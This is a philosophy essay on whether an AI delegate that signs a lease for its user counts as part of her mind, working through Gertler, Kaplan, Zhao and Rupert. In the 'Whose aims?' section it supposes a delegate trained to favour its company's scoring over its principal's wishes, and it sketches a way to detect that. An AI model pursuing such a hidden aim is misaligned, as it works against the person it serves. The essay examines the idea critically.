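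Midtended cognition lies in the middle of the depth scale. Exchanging whole sentences and paragraphs counts as conversation, so Ruth's letter to her brother is at best a borderline case of midtended cognition. It would have been a clearer case if the delegate had finished her sentences as she typed. The lease is at one extreme of each scale, because the delegate drew on eight years of her life and then presented her with a finished contract. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo compare a landlord who picks the new paint for a tenant's flat with a mother who picks decorations for her child's new home. The mother knows far more than the landlord does about the person she is choosing for, but she is still someone else making the choice.

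Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo consider midtended cognition closer to social cognition than to the classic cases of extended cognition, but they don't regard generative AI as a second agent. They argue that human behaviour is purposeful, while the behaviour of these systems is only purpose-structured. The stop signs in a city are arranged to prevent crashes, but they have no purposes themselves. In their view, a program that learned from traffic data to arrange signs sensibly still would not want to prevent crashes.

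Their position therefore counts against both calling the lease midtended and calling the delegate an agent. It rests on the claim that these systems lack genuine autonomy and understanding. That claim was easier to defend for programs that complete a sentence and wait, because a delegate that notices a deadline, compares offers and bargains at least behaves as if it were pursuing a goal.

### Gertler's robot

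In the same draft, Gertler considers a machine that acts on what its owner has written down. She distinguishes occurrent beliefs, which are present in a person's thoughts at the time, from standing beliefs, which are not. Her argument about the machine runs as follows:

1. Otto's notebook leads him to 53rd Street only by giving him an occurrent belief about where the museum is. If that is the only way it affects him, the occurrent belief explains his walk and the notebook is no more a part of his mind than the pavement is.
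2. So Clark and Chalmers need standing beliefs to be able to cause behaviour directly, without an occurrent belief in between.
3. Suppose they can. Otto programs a robot with the information in his notebook, and the robot goes with him to the museum and reminds him where he is going. On Clark and Chalmers's view, the robot contains some of his standing beliefs.
4. The movements that this information causes the robot to make would then seem to be Otto's own behaviour.

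Gertler takes this result as a reason to deny that standing beliefs cause behaviour directly. One could try to avoid the result by requiring that Otto's behaviour involve his own body. She replies that this goes against the spirit of Clark and Chalmers's principle that there is nothing sacred about skull and skin, and that it would be hard to exclude the robot on principle while including artificial limbs. The requirement would also be too weak. If the stored information led the robot to hit Otto's knee and his leg shot out, his beliefs would have caused a kick that involved his body, but the kick would not be something he did.

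The knee example is the weaker one, because beliefs and desires inside the head can also cause movements that are not actions. A waiter who longs to drop soup on a rude customer may be so shaken by the thought that his hands tremble and he drops it. Everyone needs an account of the right way for a desire to cause an action, and a defender can use the same account to exclude the kick.

Gertler's robot is harder to deal with, because some defenders of delegates would happily accept step 4. They want to say that Ruth acts when her delegate acts. They see this as the attraction of the theory, so Gertler's argument will not persuade them unless they come to find it absurd, as she does. But the proxy account shows that they don't need to accept step 4. Ruth can count as having turned down the conference because she authorised the delegate to decline it, even if the delegate's message was not her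 own behaviour. The lease also goes beyond Gertler's example, because her robot acts on what Otto recorded, whereas Ruth had recorded nothing about how long her lease should be.

Gertler's 2007 article defends a narrow view of the mind, which would exclude the delegate regardless of the robot example. The example is still worth considering for people who reject that view.

### Whose aims?

A delegate may have aims of its own, because training also shapes what it does, and the people who train it may not want what its principal wants. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo note that reinforcement learning, often with human feedback, keeps a system's behaviour within the bounds of human expectations, goals and values. Ruth is only one of those humans. If the company scored delegates by how rarely customers complained, for example, her delegate might come to prefer long leases because customers could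 complain at each renewal.

One could look for such an aim by telling the delegate that the company's scoring favoured long leases while Ruth wanted a short one. If it chose a long lease, it would not simply be acting on her preference. A single choice would be weak evidence, since the delegate might have judged that a long lease would serve her better. That explanation would be much less plausible if the delegate favoured the scoring over her wishes across many kinds of decision.

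Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo could say that a preference for whatever scores well is just another structure that human purposes have left in a machine. But people also get many of their aims from upbringing, and an ambition that Ruth's mother gave her is still Ruth's. The delegate's aim isn't Ruth's, which matters for deciding whether the delegate is part of her, and it may not matter much whether the aim is truly the delegate's own. If the delegate chose a two-year lease to avoid complaints, something other than Ruth's interests determined the length, even if it was only the company's scoring system.

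However, different aims do not by themselves show that the delegate is not part of the person, because people often have conflicting motives. A smoker may want to quit and also want a cigarette, and both wishes are his. He may even hide the packet from himself, as he would from an opponent. So someone who thinks the delegate is part of Ruth can say that she and it disagree about leases as the smoker disagrees with himself.

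The comparison fails because a craving has no knowledge of its own and can lead to action only through the smoker's legs and his knowledge of where the shop is. The delegate has its own information about the rental market and its own means of signing things. Rupert reports that List and Philip Pettit define an agent as anything that has representations and motivations and can combine them appropriately to act on its surroundings. Rupert finds this definition too schematic to show that groups have minds like ours, and he would probably say the same about a delegate. Still, it captures what the craving lacks, and Ruth's delegate appears to meet it without any help from her during the negotiation.

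A delegate could therefore be a second agent even if it wanted only what Ruth wanted. A secretary whose only ambition is her employer's success is still another person. Different aims make the second agent easier to notice, but perfect loyalty would not make the delegate any more a part of Ruth.

### A delegate much cleverer than its principal

A large gap in ability doesn't settle whether the delegate is a second agent either. Ruth's visual system is part of her, even though it does things she could not do by conscious calculation. If one part of a person can be much better than the rest of her at judging distances, there is no obvious reason another part could not be much better at judging leases.

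The gap does make the trust-and-glue conditions less useful. People scrutinise one another's opinions partly because they can sometimes catch a mistake. If the delegate were almost always right and Ruth could not follow its reasons, checking would waste her time and she would stop. She would then accept what it told her as automatically as she accepts her own memories, and it would pass Clark's test more easily than a delegate she could argue with. But she would have stopped checking because it was so far ahead of her, and people defer to a brilliant doctor for the same reason.

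Gertler describes an extreme version of this problem, in which a demon controls Elsa's thoughts. The demon is always there, it puts beliefs directly into her mind, and she can't help accepting them. Elsa once thought it was virtuous and gave it general permission to decide what she should believe. Gertler argues that this case meets all four of Clark and Chalmers's conditions, though counting that permission as past endorsement is generous. But if Elsa wonders whether something outside her is controlling her thoughts, the answer seems to be yes. A defender of the conditions could insist that the demon has become part of Elsa, but then even complete domination by another agent would count as an extension of her mind.

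If everyone had such a delegate from childhood, it is also unclear whether the delegate would be a proxy. Ludwig discusses a court-appointed guardian who manages a child's assets. The guardian acts in the child's name, but we do not say that the child buys and sells property through him, because she never authorised him. A delegate that parents chose for their newborn would be in the same position. The child could authorise it herself when she grew up, and Ludwig allows that people can accept an arrangement without knowing its details, as they accept contracts without reading the small print. By then, though, she might have learned most of what she knew about the delegate from the delegate itself.

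## Can experiments on the pair show that the delegate is a part?

To learn which things are parts of a living process and which merely affect it, biologists usually interfere with something and watch what happens. Some philosophers hope to settle the dispute over extended minds in the same way. If the method works, researchers could find out whether Ruth's delegate is part of her thinking by experimenting on the two of them, without first agreeing on what thinking is.

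### Changing the part and changing the whole

Kaplan, who proposed the method for extended cognition in 2012, first explains why the strength of a connection is a poor guide to whether something is part of a mechanism. A toaster depends completely on electricity, but the generator that supplies it is not part of the toasting mechanism. When neurons fire, blood flow to that region of the brain increases so reliably that scanners use it as a sign of activity, yet the extra blood does nothing to produce the firing. The skin is also an unreliable boundary. A gecko can climb a wall because of very weak forces between the tiny hairs on its feet and the wall's surface, and those forces depend on the wall as well as on the gecko.

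Kaplan borrows a test called mutual manipulability from Carl Craver, a philosopher of science. By this test, something is a component of a process if changing either one changes the other. For example, a mouse searches a pool of cloudy water for a hidden platform. Interfering with its hippocampus changes how it navigates, and giving it the task changes what its hippocampus does. The mouse's stomach is inside it too, but digestion is not part of how it navigates.

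In symbols, let φ stand for what the suspected component is doing and Ψ for what the whole is doing. Gillett, Whyte and colleagues (2022), in *Defending the use of the mutual manipulability criterion*, restate Kaplan's two conditions:

- Bottom-up: if an experimenter sets φ to φ₁, then Ψ takes the value f(φ₁), or some distribution of values that depends on φ₁.
- Top-down: if an experimenter sets Ψ to Ψ₁, then φ takes the value f(Ψ₁), or some distribution of values that depends on Ψ₁.

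Their main example is an experiment by Dana Ballard and colleagues, in which people used a mouse to copy a pattern of coloured blocks on a screen. Someone using her full working memory would have needed to look at the pattern only four times. But people tended to look at it once before picking up a block, apparently to check the colour, and again before putting the block down, to check its position. When the experimenters made them keep their eyes on the centre of the screen, they took about three times as long. So setting the task changes people's eye movements, and how well they do it changes when those movements are prevented. Gillett and colleagues, who include Kaplan, conclude that eye movements can serve a function usually credited to memory in the brain. This is evidence about something outside the brain, but not about anything outside the body.

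Researchers could run both halves of the test on Ruth. For the bottom-up half, they might secretly set her delegate to give more weight to flexibility and less to price. It would then suggest different flats and holidays, and after a few months Ruth might well start avoiding long commitments herself. For the top-down half, they might ask her to plan a month in Lisbon. She would consult the delegate, which would look up what she had enjoyed on earlier trips and begin comparing fares. The delegate seems to pass easily. Gravity would fail because Ruth's planning would not change it, even though changing gravity would affect her planning.

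### Where the test goes wrong

However, Ruth's landlord would pass the test too. If he raises the rent, her plans change, and if she plans to move out, he starts looking for another tenant. Krickel makes the same point about sleep in *Extended Cognition, The New Mechanists’ Mutual Manipulability Criterion*. Being tired makes people sleep, and sleeping makes them less tired, but neither is part of the other. Without some further requirement, then, using the test leads to the fallacy it was meant to avoid, treating a coupled thing as a part.

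Craver's original version also required that the component already be a part of the whole, in the sense of lying within the same stretch of space and time. Kaplan left this requirement out, and he and his co-authors now say they regret it. Baumgartner and Wilutzky, in *Is it possible to experimentally determine the extension of cognition?*, object that restoring it would make the test useless here, because the dispute between the two camps is about what lies within a thought process.

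Krickel replies that the requirement is weak. The mouse's stomach meets it, so a defender can assume that it is met without assuming that anything outside the brain is a component. She also thinks it would be odd to deny that the eye movements fall within the copying, as if people stopped copying whenever their eyes moved and restarted afterwards. That seems right about eye movements, which last a fraction of a second, but it is less convincing about a delegate. Ruth may ask about Lisbon, go for a swim, and come back to three itineraries. It would be natural to say that she stopped planning while she swam and that the delegate carried on.

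Baumgartner and Wilutzky also object that the test relies on ideal interventions, which are perfectly controlled experiments where changing one thing can affect a second only by way of the first. Suppose Ruth's planning consists of certain events in her brain and her delegate. Nobody could then change her planning without changing some of those events, just as nobody can change the shape of a brick wall without moving any bricks. A request to plan a trip would alter her planning and the delegate together, rather than altering the delegate by way of her planning. Baumgartner and Wilutzky call such interventions fat-handed. If the test allows only ideal interventions, no component can ever pass, which leads to the absurd conclusion that even neurons are not components of anyone's thinking.

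One could relax the rule and allow an experiment to change two things at once when one of them partly or wholly makes up the other. But then we would need to know whether Ruth's planning partly consists of what the delegate does before we could tell whether the experiment was fair. The results would also fit a rival explanation, in which the request separately causes Ruth's planning and the delegate's activity. Baumgartner and Wilutzky conclude that experiments can show that something is not a component but can never show that it is. The choice between the remaining explanations depends on what we value in a theory. Treating the delegate as a component would explain why nobody manages to change the planning and the delegate separately, and it predicts that nobody will. Treating it as only a cause is simpler. We are then back to Rupert's argument from simplicity, which the experiments were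 supposed to replace.

### From start to finish

Gillett and colleagues answer the technical objection with a new version of the test, taken from Craver, Glennan and Povich's *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*. Researchers describe a process by what starts it and what it ends in, then look for whatever lies on the causal path between the two, without intervening on the whole. In the copying experiment, the process starts with the instructions and the pattern and ends with the finished copy. The researchers provide the instructions and pattern, watch the eye movements, and check that the copy gets made. Then they block the eye movements and see what happens to the copy. These experiments involve only ordinary causes and effects, so none of them requires a fat-handed intervention.

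The new version has an awkward result for Ruth's lease. The renewal began when the old lease was about to run out and ended with a signed contract, and the delegate's reasoning came in between. If researchers had blocked that reasoning, there would have been no contract. But if they had kept Ruth asleep for the whole negotiation, the contract would have been the same. Her brain had helped to produce the delegate's records years earlier, but nothing it did that week was on the path to the contract. So by this test, the delegate is a component of the renewal and Ruth, as she was that week, is not.

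A defender might say that we chose the wrong process and should look at how Ruth manages her housing over many years. She is certainly a component of that. Smart (2022) points out in *Toward a Mechanistic Account of Extended Cognition* that the boundaries of a mechanism depend on what we want to explain. Someone who wants to explain how a person did a sum on paper will include the pencil, while someone who wants to explain why she wrote a 7 at a certain point will look only inside her. Both could accept the same test for components and still disagree about whether her thinking is extended. We have to choose where a process starts and finishes before experiments can show what lies between.

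The new version may also have lost what made the original attractive. *Rethinking interlevel experiments* argues that it reduces being a component to causal mediation, which means passing on one thing's effect to another. For example, if Ruth rings the passport office to ask whether her passport is still valid, the clerk mediates between her question and the answer she gets. Baumgartner and Casini, in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, also deny that the new version keeps the spirit of the original. *From mutual manipulation to cognitive extension* makes a bolder claim, that when things influence each other continuously, a cause can in the right circumstances also be a constituent. That may be true, but a thermostat and the air in a room also influence each other continuously, so the claim would depend mostly on what the right circumstances are.

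### Arms and gestures

Krickel accepts mutual manipulability but thinks it is too permissive. In the copying experiment, people also used their arms. Holding someone's arm still makes the copying worse, and changing the pattern changes how the arm moves. The arm is therefore a component of the copying, yet no one would say that this shows memory extending into the arm.

Krickel's solution is to ask whether a component turns up however we test the ability. If people had described aloud where each block should go, they would have needed the same memory but not their arms. So arm movements are components of one way of showing the ability, not of the ability itself. Gestures are a more promising case. People gesture on the phone and in the dark, gesture more as a problem gets harder, and solve fewer problems when they have to keep their hands still. Krickel thinks gestures may turn out to be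 a real component of solving spatial problems, but proving it would require finding them in every way of testing that ability.

Ruth's delegate does badly by this standard. If researchers took her phone and asked her to plan a trip with a pencil and a map, she would probably be slow and forget something, but she would produce a plan. The delegate, like the arm, is involved in only some ways of testing her.

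Krickel does allow that different kinds of people may do the same thing with different components, since a chip in someone's brain could do what neurons do in everyone else. A defender could say that testing Ruth without her delegate is as unfair as testing Diva's arithmetic with her silicon circuit switched off. But we let Diva keep her circuit because we already think of it as part of her, and the test was supposed to find out whether the delegate is part of Ruth.

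### A proposal for people and AI

*Operationalizing Extended Cognition in Human–AI Systems*, a short proposal from April 2026, would apply mutual manipulability to people who use language models. Researchers would alter a model's memory, context or training and look for changes in how the person reasons. They would also alter the person's goals or prompts and look for changes in the model's outputs and internal workings. To count as an extended cognitive system, a pair would have to pass both tests and score highly on Richard Heersmink's eight dimensions of integration. The proposal suggests ways to measure these things, such as tracking whether the person's and the model's outputs converge in meaning, but it reports no results.

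Some evidence already supports the first half. Zhao cites a study by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, who found that writing with the help of an opinionated language model moved people's stated opinions towards the model's. The second half is hardly in doubt, because everyone who types a question into a chatbot changes what the chatbot does. Almost any chatbot with a regular user would therefore pass, and the integration scores alone would have to decide whether a delegate is part of the person.

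The proposal also departs from Craver's test, because Craver compares a part with a whole, while these experiments compare the two members of a pair with each other. If changing the delegate changes Ruth and changing Ruth changes the delegate, we have learned that they are coupled, but so are a rider and her horse, and the horse is not part of the rider.

### Gradual Cognitive Externalization

Zhao's theory, Gradual Cognitive Externalization, requires more than influence in both directions. An AI system that starts as a model of how someone thinks becomes part of her thinking only if it meets three criteria.

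The first is that the person and the system adapt to each other. Zhao expresses this with mutual information, a measure of how much one could learn about the state of one thing by knowing the state of another:

I(Hₜ; Aₜ) > τ

Here Hₜ is the human's state at time t, Aₜ is the AI's, and τ is a threshold. An ordinary tool such as a hammer would score low, since its condition reveals very little about what its owner is thinking.

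The second criterion is functional equivalence. The system must produce what the person would have produced, so that judges cannot tell the difference. It must also cope with new situations about as consistently as she does, and its internal states must be organised in a way that matches the subject, for example by treating as similar the things that she finds similar. Zhao writes φ(c, S) for how well a system S performs a mental function c, on a scale from 0 to 1, and requires that

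φ(c, Aₜ) ≥ (1 − δ) φ(c, H₀)

where H₀ is the person before she had the system and δ is a margin set by how much people differ. If people can predict their own scheduling decisions for the next day with 75% accuracy, and the margin is 8%, the AI has to reach 69%.

High mutual information does not show that either thing affects the other. Two clocks that take their time from the same radio signal will agree perfectly even though neither influences the other. The third criterion, causal coupling, deals with this:

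P(Hₜ₊₁ | do(Aₜ := a′)) ≠ P(Hₜ₊₁)

The term do(Aₜ := a′) means that an experimenter sets the AI's state to a′. If this changes what the person is likely to think or do next, the AI has an effect on her. Zhao adds that the effect must be personal, so that the same change would affect Ruth differently from other users.

He then sorts systems into five levels by a score, E, that compares how well the AI performs the person's mental functions with how well she performed them before she had it.

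| Level | Score | What happens | Zhao's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: Static | E below 0.2 | It only stores things | Notebook, file system |
| 1: Reactive | E below 0.2 | It learns from the user, but not the reverse | Autocomplete, spell-check |
| 2: Coupled | E from 0.2 to 0.5 | Each adapts to the other | Copilot, personal AI assistants |
| 3: Substitutive | E of 0.5 or more | It performs a function as well as the user | Predictive scheduling, writing in the user's style |
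| 4: Integrated | E of 0.5 or more | It does so coherently across many areas | None yet |

Zhao treats systems on levels 0 and 1 as tools. At level 2, a system stops being a model of the person and becomes a component of her thinking. This has two odd consequences. Otto's notebook falls on level 0, so the theory builds on the extended mind but counts its standard example as mere tool use. Also, Zhao says that all three criteria are necessary, but systems achieve functional equivalence only at level 3, so those on level 2 seem to become components before they meet all three.

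A further worry is that the score E measures what the AI can do, not what it and Ruth do together. The closer E gets to 1, the less the AI depends on her, as one would also expect of a good replacement. Zhao says that if someone cut the connection, the system would become an "autonomous replica" able to carry out the person's mental functions.

The whole theory is a proposal that still needs long-term studies of people and their AI systems. Zhao lists results that would refute it. For example, the AI's predictions of a person might stop improving for more than two years despite at least ten times as much data about her, or people might not measurably adapt to their systems. He thinks two to three years of such studies could confirm or refute his predictions.

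### Weather models and thermostats

Zhao says the strongest challenge to his theory is that an accurate model of Ruth need not be part of Ruth, just as an accurate model of the weather is not part of the atmosphere. He answers that a weather model sits outside the atmosphere, whereas an AI in constant exchange with its user is inside the process it models. But if a government used a weather model to decide when to seed clouds, and fed the results back into the model, the model would be in constant exchange with the atmosphere without being part of it.

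Zhao's second answer relies on his central premise that no mental function of the kind his theory covers needs an ingredient that is invisible in behaviour. If the critic's missing ingredient never shows up in what a person does, it has no function, and if it does show up, the AI will eventually learn it. Zhao grants that the premise is least plausible for conscious experience and self-awareness, and says that the theory fails wherever the premise is false.

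For planning and choosing, the premise may well be true. A model of a storm produces no rain, but a good enough model of someone doing sums does the sums, and a good enough model of someone planning may itself plan. This is a reason to think that the delegate plans, but not that its planning is Ruth's. Zhao challenges critics to name an observable property that a genuine part of her thinking would have and the delegate lacks. They need not look for a hidden feature inside the delegate, because their doubt is about its relation to her.

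Zhao's reply about thermostats is more successful. A thermostat affects the temperature of a house and responds to it, yet it is not part of how the owner thinks about being warm. Zhao says it fails functional equivalence because it holds one setting and can't apply the owner's preferences in a new situation, such as a hotel room or a tent. This requirement rules out simple devices, but a capable delegate would meet it, and so would a capable person.

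### Taking the delegate away

If Ruth's delegate were part of her thinking, she should think worse without it. Zhao's first criterion requires, in part, that removing the system harm the person's performance more than switching to an equivalent tool would. Researchers have begun to measure what happens when people who are used to AI have to work without it.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four clinics in Poland that had started using AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. They compared examinations that doctors carried out without the AI in the three months before it arrived with those in the three months after, 1,443 in all. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Nobody assigned doctors or patients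 at random, so something else, such as a heavier workload, may explain some of the drop.

Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, ran a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints instead of answers, and some with only their books and notes. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the hinting version by 127%. In an exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than students who had used only books and notes, while students who had used the hinting version scored about the same as the books-only group.

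These results matter to anyone deciding how to use AI, but they do not show whether it is part of its user. The extended and embedded views both predict that someone who loses her AI will do worse, just as they both predict that Otto will struggle without his notebook. In *The Extracted Mind*, Loock suggests another reading, on which skills can move from a person into her tools, and it also predicts lower scores.

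If anything, the studies show that an AI can cause harm with little integration. The system in the Polish clinics marks suspicious spots on a screen in the same way for every doctor, so by Zhao's criteria it is only a tool. In Turkey, only the version that engaged students in more of the thinking left them no worse off. How badly someone does alone seems to depend more on what she stopped practising than on how closely she and the AI worked together.

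Zhao recognises that an AI might erode its user's skills, and suggests testing the pair as well as the person. If the user's thinking has spread into the AI, the two together should do at least as well as she did alone before she had it. If she has only lost skills, both she and the pair should do worse on new problems. The result would be useful, but it wouldn't show that the AI is part of her, since a carpenter also does at least as well with a power saw as he did with a handsaw, and the saw is not part of him. Replacing Ruth's delegate with an equally able one that had never met her would be more revealing than removing it, because it would show how much she relied on what the two had built up together. But that reliance wouldn't show that the delegate is part of her either, since people also work less well with a new colleague than with one they have known for years.

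### Ruth's adviser

Suppose Ruth has phoned Miriam, a retired accountant, before every big decision for twenty years. Miriam knows what Ruth earns, what she regrets and which of her enthusiasms will pass. Ruth has learned to think about risk much as Miriam does, and Miriam has learned to care about things that matter to Ruth, such as being able to walk to a park. When Miriam goes into hospital for three months, Ruth dithers and makes a bad investment.

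Miriam passes the test of mutual manipulability. If someone gives her a wrong figure for interest rates, Ruth's plans change, and if Ruth starts planning to buy a house, Miriam starts thinking about mortgages. She is also on the path from many of Ruth's questions to Ruth's answers. She would probably do well on Zhao's criteria too. He proposes to set the threshold for mutual information by measuring human collaborators working on the same task, so a pair who know each other better than most collaborators do should exceed it. What Miriam says affects Ruth in ways it would not affect anyone else. And if Miriam can predict Ruth's financial decisions as well as Ruth can, and can write to the bank in Ruth's style, she is functionally equivalent to Ruth for those purposes.

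Zhao could accept that Miriam is part of Ruth's thinking, much as Clark and Chalmers allowed for couples. But, as with the husband who chooses a birthday present, that wouldn't mean Ruth had decided whatever Miriam decided. Defenders who want to say that a person decides whatever their delegate decides need a condition that the delegate meets and Miriam doesn't.

They might require that the component have no mind of its own. Miriam would fail, but a delegate would also become less likely to pass as it became more capable. Or they might require that the component exist only for Ruth. Miriam would fail because she has grandchildren and a garden, and the delegate would seem to pass because it only looks after Ruth. But a perfectly devoted secretary would pass too, and the language model underneath the delegate may be serving many other people at the same time.

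Smart's discussion of what he calls cognitive ownership is more helpful. He compares a person who uses an AI system as part of her own thinking with an AI system that uses a person as part of its processing, perhaps by having her label a picture it cannot make out. The parts, their connections and the flow of information could be the same in both cases. If so, experiments that trace which part affects which cannot show whose process it is. Smart notes that philosophers have tried to settle ownership by asking who created the process, who controls it or who deserves credit for the result, but he considers the question open.

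Control looks the most promising of these. We could require that the principal direct the process as it runs, by deciding what goes into it and how to use what comes out. Otto does this with his notebook, but Ruth does not do it with Miriam, who thinks about mortgages in her own way and has to be persuaded if Ruth disagrees. So the condition includes the notebook and excludes the adviser, as most defenders would want.

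The delegate meets the condition in only some of its work. It met the condition when Ruth directed its work on the letter to her brother, but not when it renewed her lease, because there it chose what to consider, when to stop bargaining and what to accept. Ruth could have forbidden it to act, but that isn't enough to meet the condition, since she could also have told Miriam to mind her own business. The further a delegate's planning went beyond what Ruth could follow, the less often it would meet the condition, unless it found a way to let her direct it.

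A defender will object that Ruth does not control most of what happens in her own brain, including whatever made her dislike low ceilings. If control were necessary for every part of a person, much of her mind would not be hers. One could require control only of things outside the head, but one would then have to explain why the processes inside belong to her, and both camps agree that being inside is not a sufficient reason.

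## Rupert's test for what belongs to one cognitive system

According to Rupert, the process behind Ruth's dislike of low ceilings is hers because it works with many other processes, in changing combinations, to produce many kinds of intelligent behaviour. He turns this idea into a criterion, the co-contribution test. The test does not require a process to be inside the skin or skull, so a delegate could in principle pass it.

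Rupert (2021), in *Cognitive Systems, Predictive Processing, and the Self*, motivates the test by distinguishing two kinds of cause. When someone plays chess, the position on the board helps to cause her next move, and so does her search for a good one. Cognitive scientists have traditionally assumed that causes like the search occur only inside the organism. Extended cognition is then the surprising claim that many causes outside the organism are of the same kind. Rupert doesn't mind whether we call that kind "cognitive", but he thinks the best way to identify it is to find the fairly stable, integrated system that produces intelligent behaviour and see which causes operate within it.

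### Counting contributions

The test uses conditional probabilities. P(A | B) is the probability that A contributes to a piece of behaviour, given that B does. Rupert sets out seven steps:

1. List the mechanisms that have made a distinctive causal contribution to any of a subject's intelligent behaviour, and form every possible set of two or more of them.
2. For each set and each kind of behaviour, divide the set into two groups in every possible way. Find the probability that one group contributes, given that everything in the other group does.
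3. Rank all these probabilities.
4. Find the natural gap between the high ones and the low ones, and discard everything below it.
5. Count how often each mechanism appears in the entries that remain, and rank the mechanisms by this number.
6. Find the gap in this second ranking, and discard the mechanisms below it.
7. The mechanisms that remain make up the subject's cognitive system.

His example is avoiding obstacles while walking. He considers only four of the mechanisms involved. One detects edges, one works out distance from the difference between the two eyes' images, one works out shape from shading, and one controls movement. These four already produce a long list:

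| Size of set | Number of sets | Probabilities for each set | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 24 |
| 4 | 1 | 14 | 14 |
| Total | 11 | | 50 |

A pair gives two probabilities, A given B and B given A. A set of three gives six, because each mechanism can depend on the other two and each two can depend on the third. The set of four gives eight by dividing it into one and three, and six more by dividing it into two pairs. (Rupert made a mistake in the published count and later corrected the total to 50.)

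P(edge detection | shape from shading) is probably close to 1, since a typical person who is using shading to get around is also using edges. P(shape from shading | movement control) may be much lower, because people can cross a familiar room in the dark. But if movement control and edge detection are both contributing, the person is almost certainly using sight to get around, and shading is very likely to be contributing too. So all four mechanisms appear in many high-probability sets, though movement control appears in fewer than the others.

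Nobody will ever do this calculation for everything a person does, but Rupert offers it as an account of what integration is, or at least as a reliable sign of it. He expects to find gaps because he thinks integrated systems are a natural kind. There might be several gaps, in which case a person could contain a tightly integrated system inside looser ones. He would then treat the most interesting form of extended cognition as a claim about the most tightly integrated system.

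### Calculators and telephones

A calculator might contribute to nearly all of Ruth's sums and so appear in many high-probability sets for arithmetic. But it contributes to nothing else, while her working memory also helps her to talk, cook and plan. Across all kinds of behaviour, the calculator therefore appears in far fewer sets than her working memory does. Rupert thinks most things outside the body are either special-purpose tools like this or used only once, so most people's cognitive systems probably end at the skin most of the time.

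Rupert leaves open that some tool, such as an iPhone, could pass his test. It would have to contribute consistently to many kinds of behaviour in many contexts, alongside a changing group of other mechanisms that did the same. Otto's notebook helps only when he needs a fact he has written down. Ruth's delegate helps her write letters, choose flats, plan holidays and argue with her insurer, so it is a much harder case for Rupert than the notebook.

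His reason for adopting the test makes the delegate even harder to dismiss. He regards flexibility as central to intelligence, and thinks people achieve it because they have many mechanisms ready to work together in different combinations. On some accounts of the brain, overlapping networks compete for control, and a slight change in what someone sees can shift her from one task to another. Writing in 2019, he thought the persistent complaint about AI was that it lacked this flexibility. A machine could play chess, answer quiz questions or drive a car, but only one of these. That complaint doesn't apply to Ruth's delegate, which isn't limited to one kind of task.

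The test also does not depend on how mechanisms work. Rupert allows that one cognitive system might contain neural networks, mechanisms that follow rules of logic and mechanisms that predict their own input. So under this test, the detailed differences between notebooks and human memory, which much of his 2004 case relied on, do not count against including something in a cognitive system.

How well the delegate does on Rupert's test depends partly on how we divide behaviour into kinds. Rupert mentions a scheme with eleven types of task, including language, mathematics, vision and memory. He is inclined to divide more finely, but thinks research should decide. Ruth talks to people all day without her delegate. If talking and writing both count as the same kind of task, language, the probability that the delegate contributes, given that her language mechanisms do, is low. If writing letters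 is a kind of its own, the probability may be close to 1. The finer division that Rupert prefers therefore strengthens the case for counting the delegate as part of Ruth's cognitive system. A delegate that had advised someone through an earpiece since childhood would probably do well under either division.

### A hundred negotiations

Suppose that in the past few years someone has conducted 100 negotiations in Ruth's name. These numbers are invented to illustrate the test. The delegate contributed to all 100, and Ruth's own deliberation contributed to 5. Then

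P(delegate | Ruth's deliberation) = 5/5 = 1

P(Ruth's deliberation | delegate) = 5/100 = 0.05

But the test applies to one subject's behaviour. If Ruth's behaviour includes only the five negotiations she took part in, we have to ignore the other 95, and both probabilities equal 1.

Suppose also that her deliberation consists of twelve mechanisms that always work together, and that the delegate counts as a single mechanism. We will consider only pairs of mechanisms and assume that 0.05 falls below the gap.

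| | Only the 5 shared negotiations count | All 100 count |
|---|---|---|
| Appearances of the delegate | 24 | 12 |
| Appearances of each of Ruth's mechanisms | 24 | 23 |

The delegate is as well integrated as anything in Ruth's head if only five negotiations count, but much less so if all 100 count, at least for this kind of behaviour. So we can't apply the test until we decide whose acts the other 95 are.

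Rupert's 2021 wording of the first step refers to behaviour "exhibited by that organism". The organism was swimming or asleep during the other 95 negotiations, so the natural reading excludes them. The delegate then gets a perfect score because we have ignored everything it did without her.

Neither answer helps show that the lease was Ruth's own doing. If we leave out the 95, the delegate may turn out to be part of her cognitive system, but the lease was one of the 95, so we have already decided that it was not her behaviour. If we include them, we need a reason to count them as hers. The reason can't be that the delegate is part of her, since that is what the test was meant to determine. It could be that she authorised the delegate to act for her, but that reason would apply equally if the delegate were a separate agent.

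A defender might propose applying the test twice. On the five shared negotiations the delegate passes, so it is part of Ruth and everything it does counts as her behaviour. That brings the other 95 negotiations back into the calculation, and the delegate's count drops from 24 to 12. If that is low enough to exclude it, the 95 are no longer hers, and the delegate passes again. With these numbers the procedure might never reach a stable answer.

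We also have to decide how many mechanisms the delegate contains. Suppose it has twelve that always work together, as Ruth's deliberation does. If all 100 negotiations count, each of the delegate's mechanisms and each of Ruth's appears 34 times in pairs. All 24 would then seem to belong to one system, although half of them usually work without the other half. Of each mechanism's 34 appearances, 22 are with partners on its own side. Two separate minds that occasionally worked together could produce the same figures.

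Psychologists rarely face this problem. In *The Self in the Age of Cognitive Science*, Rupert says that vision scientists count their subjects and track which one produced each piece of data. He says this commits them only to organisms they can identify again. This works well in a laboratory, where one person presses one button. In *Naturalism Meets the Personal Level*, Rupert quotes Jerry Fodor, who called it horribly difficult to say what a person did, as distinct from what his body or its parts did. Fodor saw no reason to think that cognitive psychology needed an answer. He may have been right about psychology, but the disagreement about Ruth's lease is over what counts as something the person did.

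### Modules, executive control and light

Clark objects that the test might not work for a brain made of modules, which are largely self-contained systems that each handle a particular task. If integration depends on interaction, a modular brain would seem to contain several cognitive systems. Rupert replies that the test requires only that two mechanisms tend to contribute to the same behaviour, not that they interact. Even if speech and vision never affected each other, some visual mechanism would probably contribute whenever someone answered a question, because she would usually be looking at the person she was answering. He compares such mechanisms to two people, Pat and Terry, who might tend to give to the same charity without either influencing the other.

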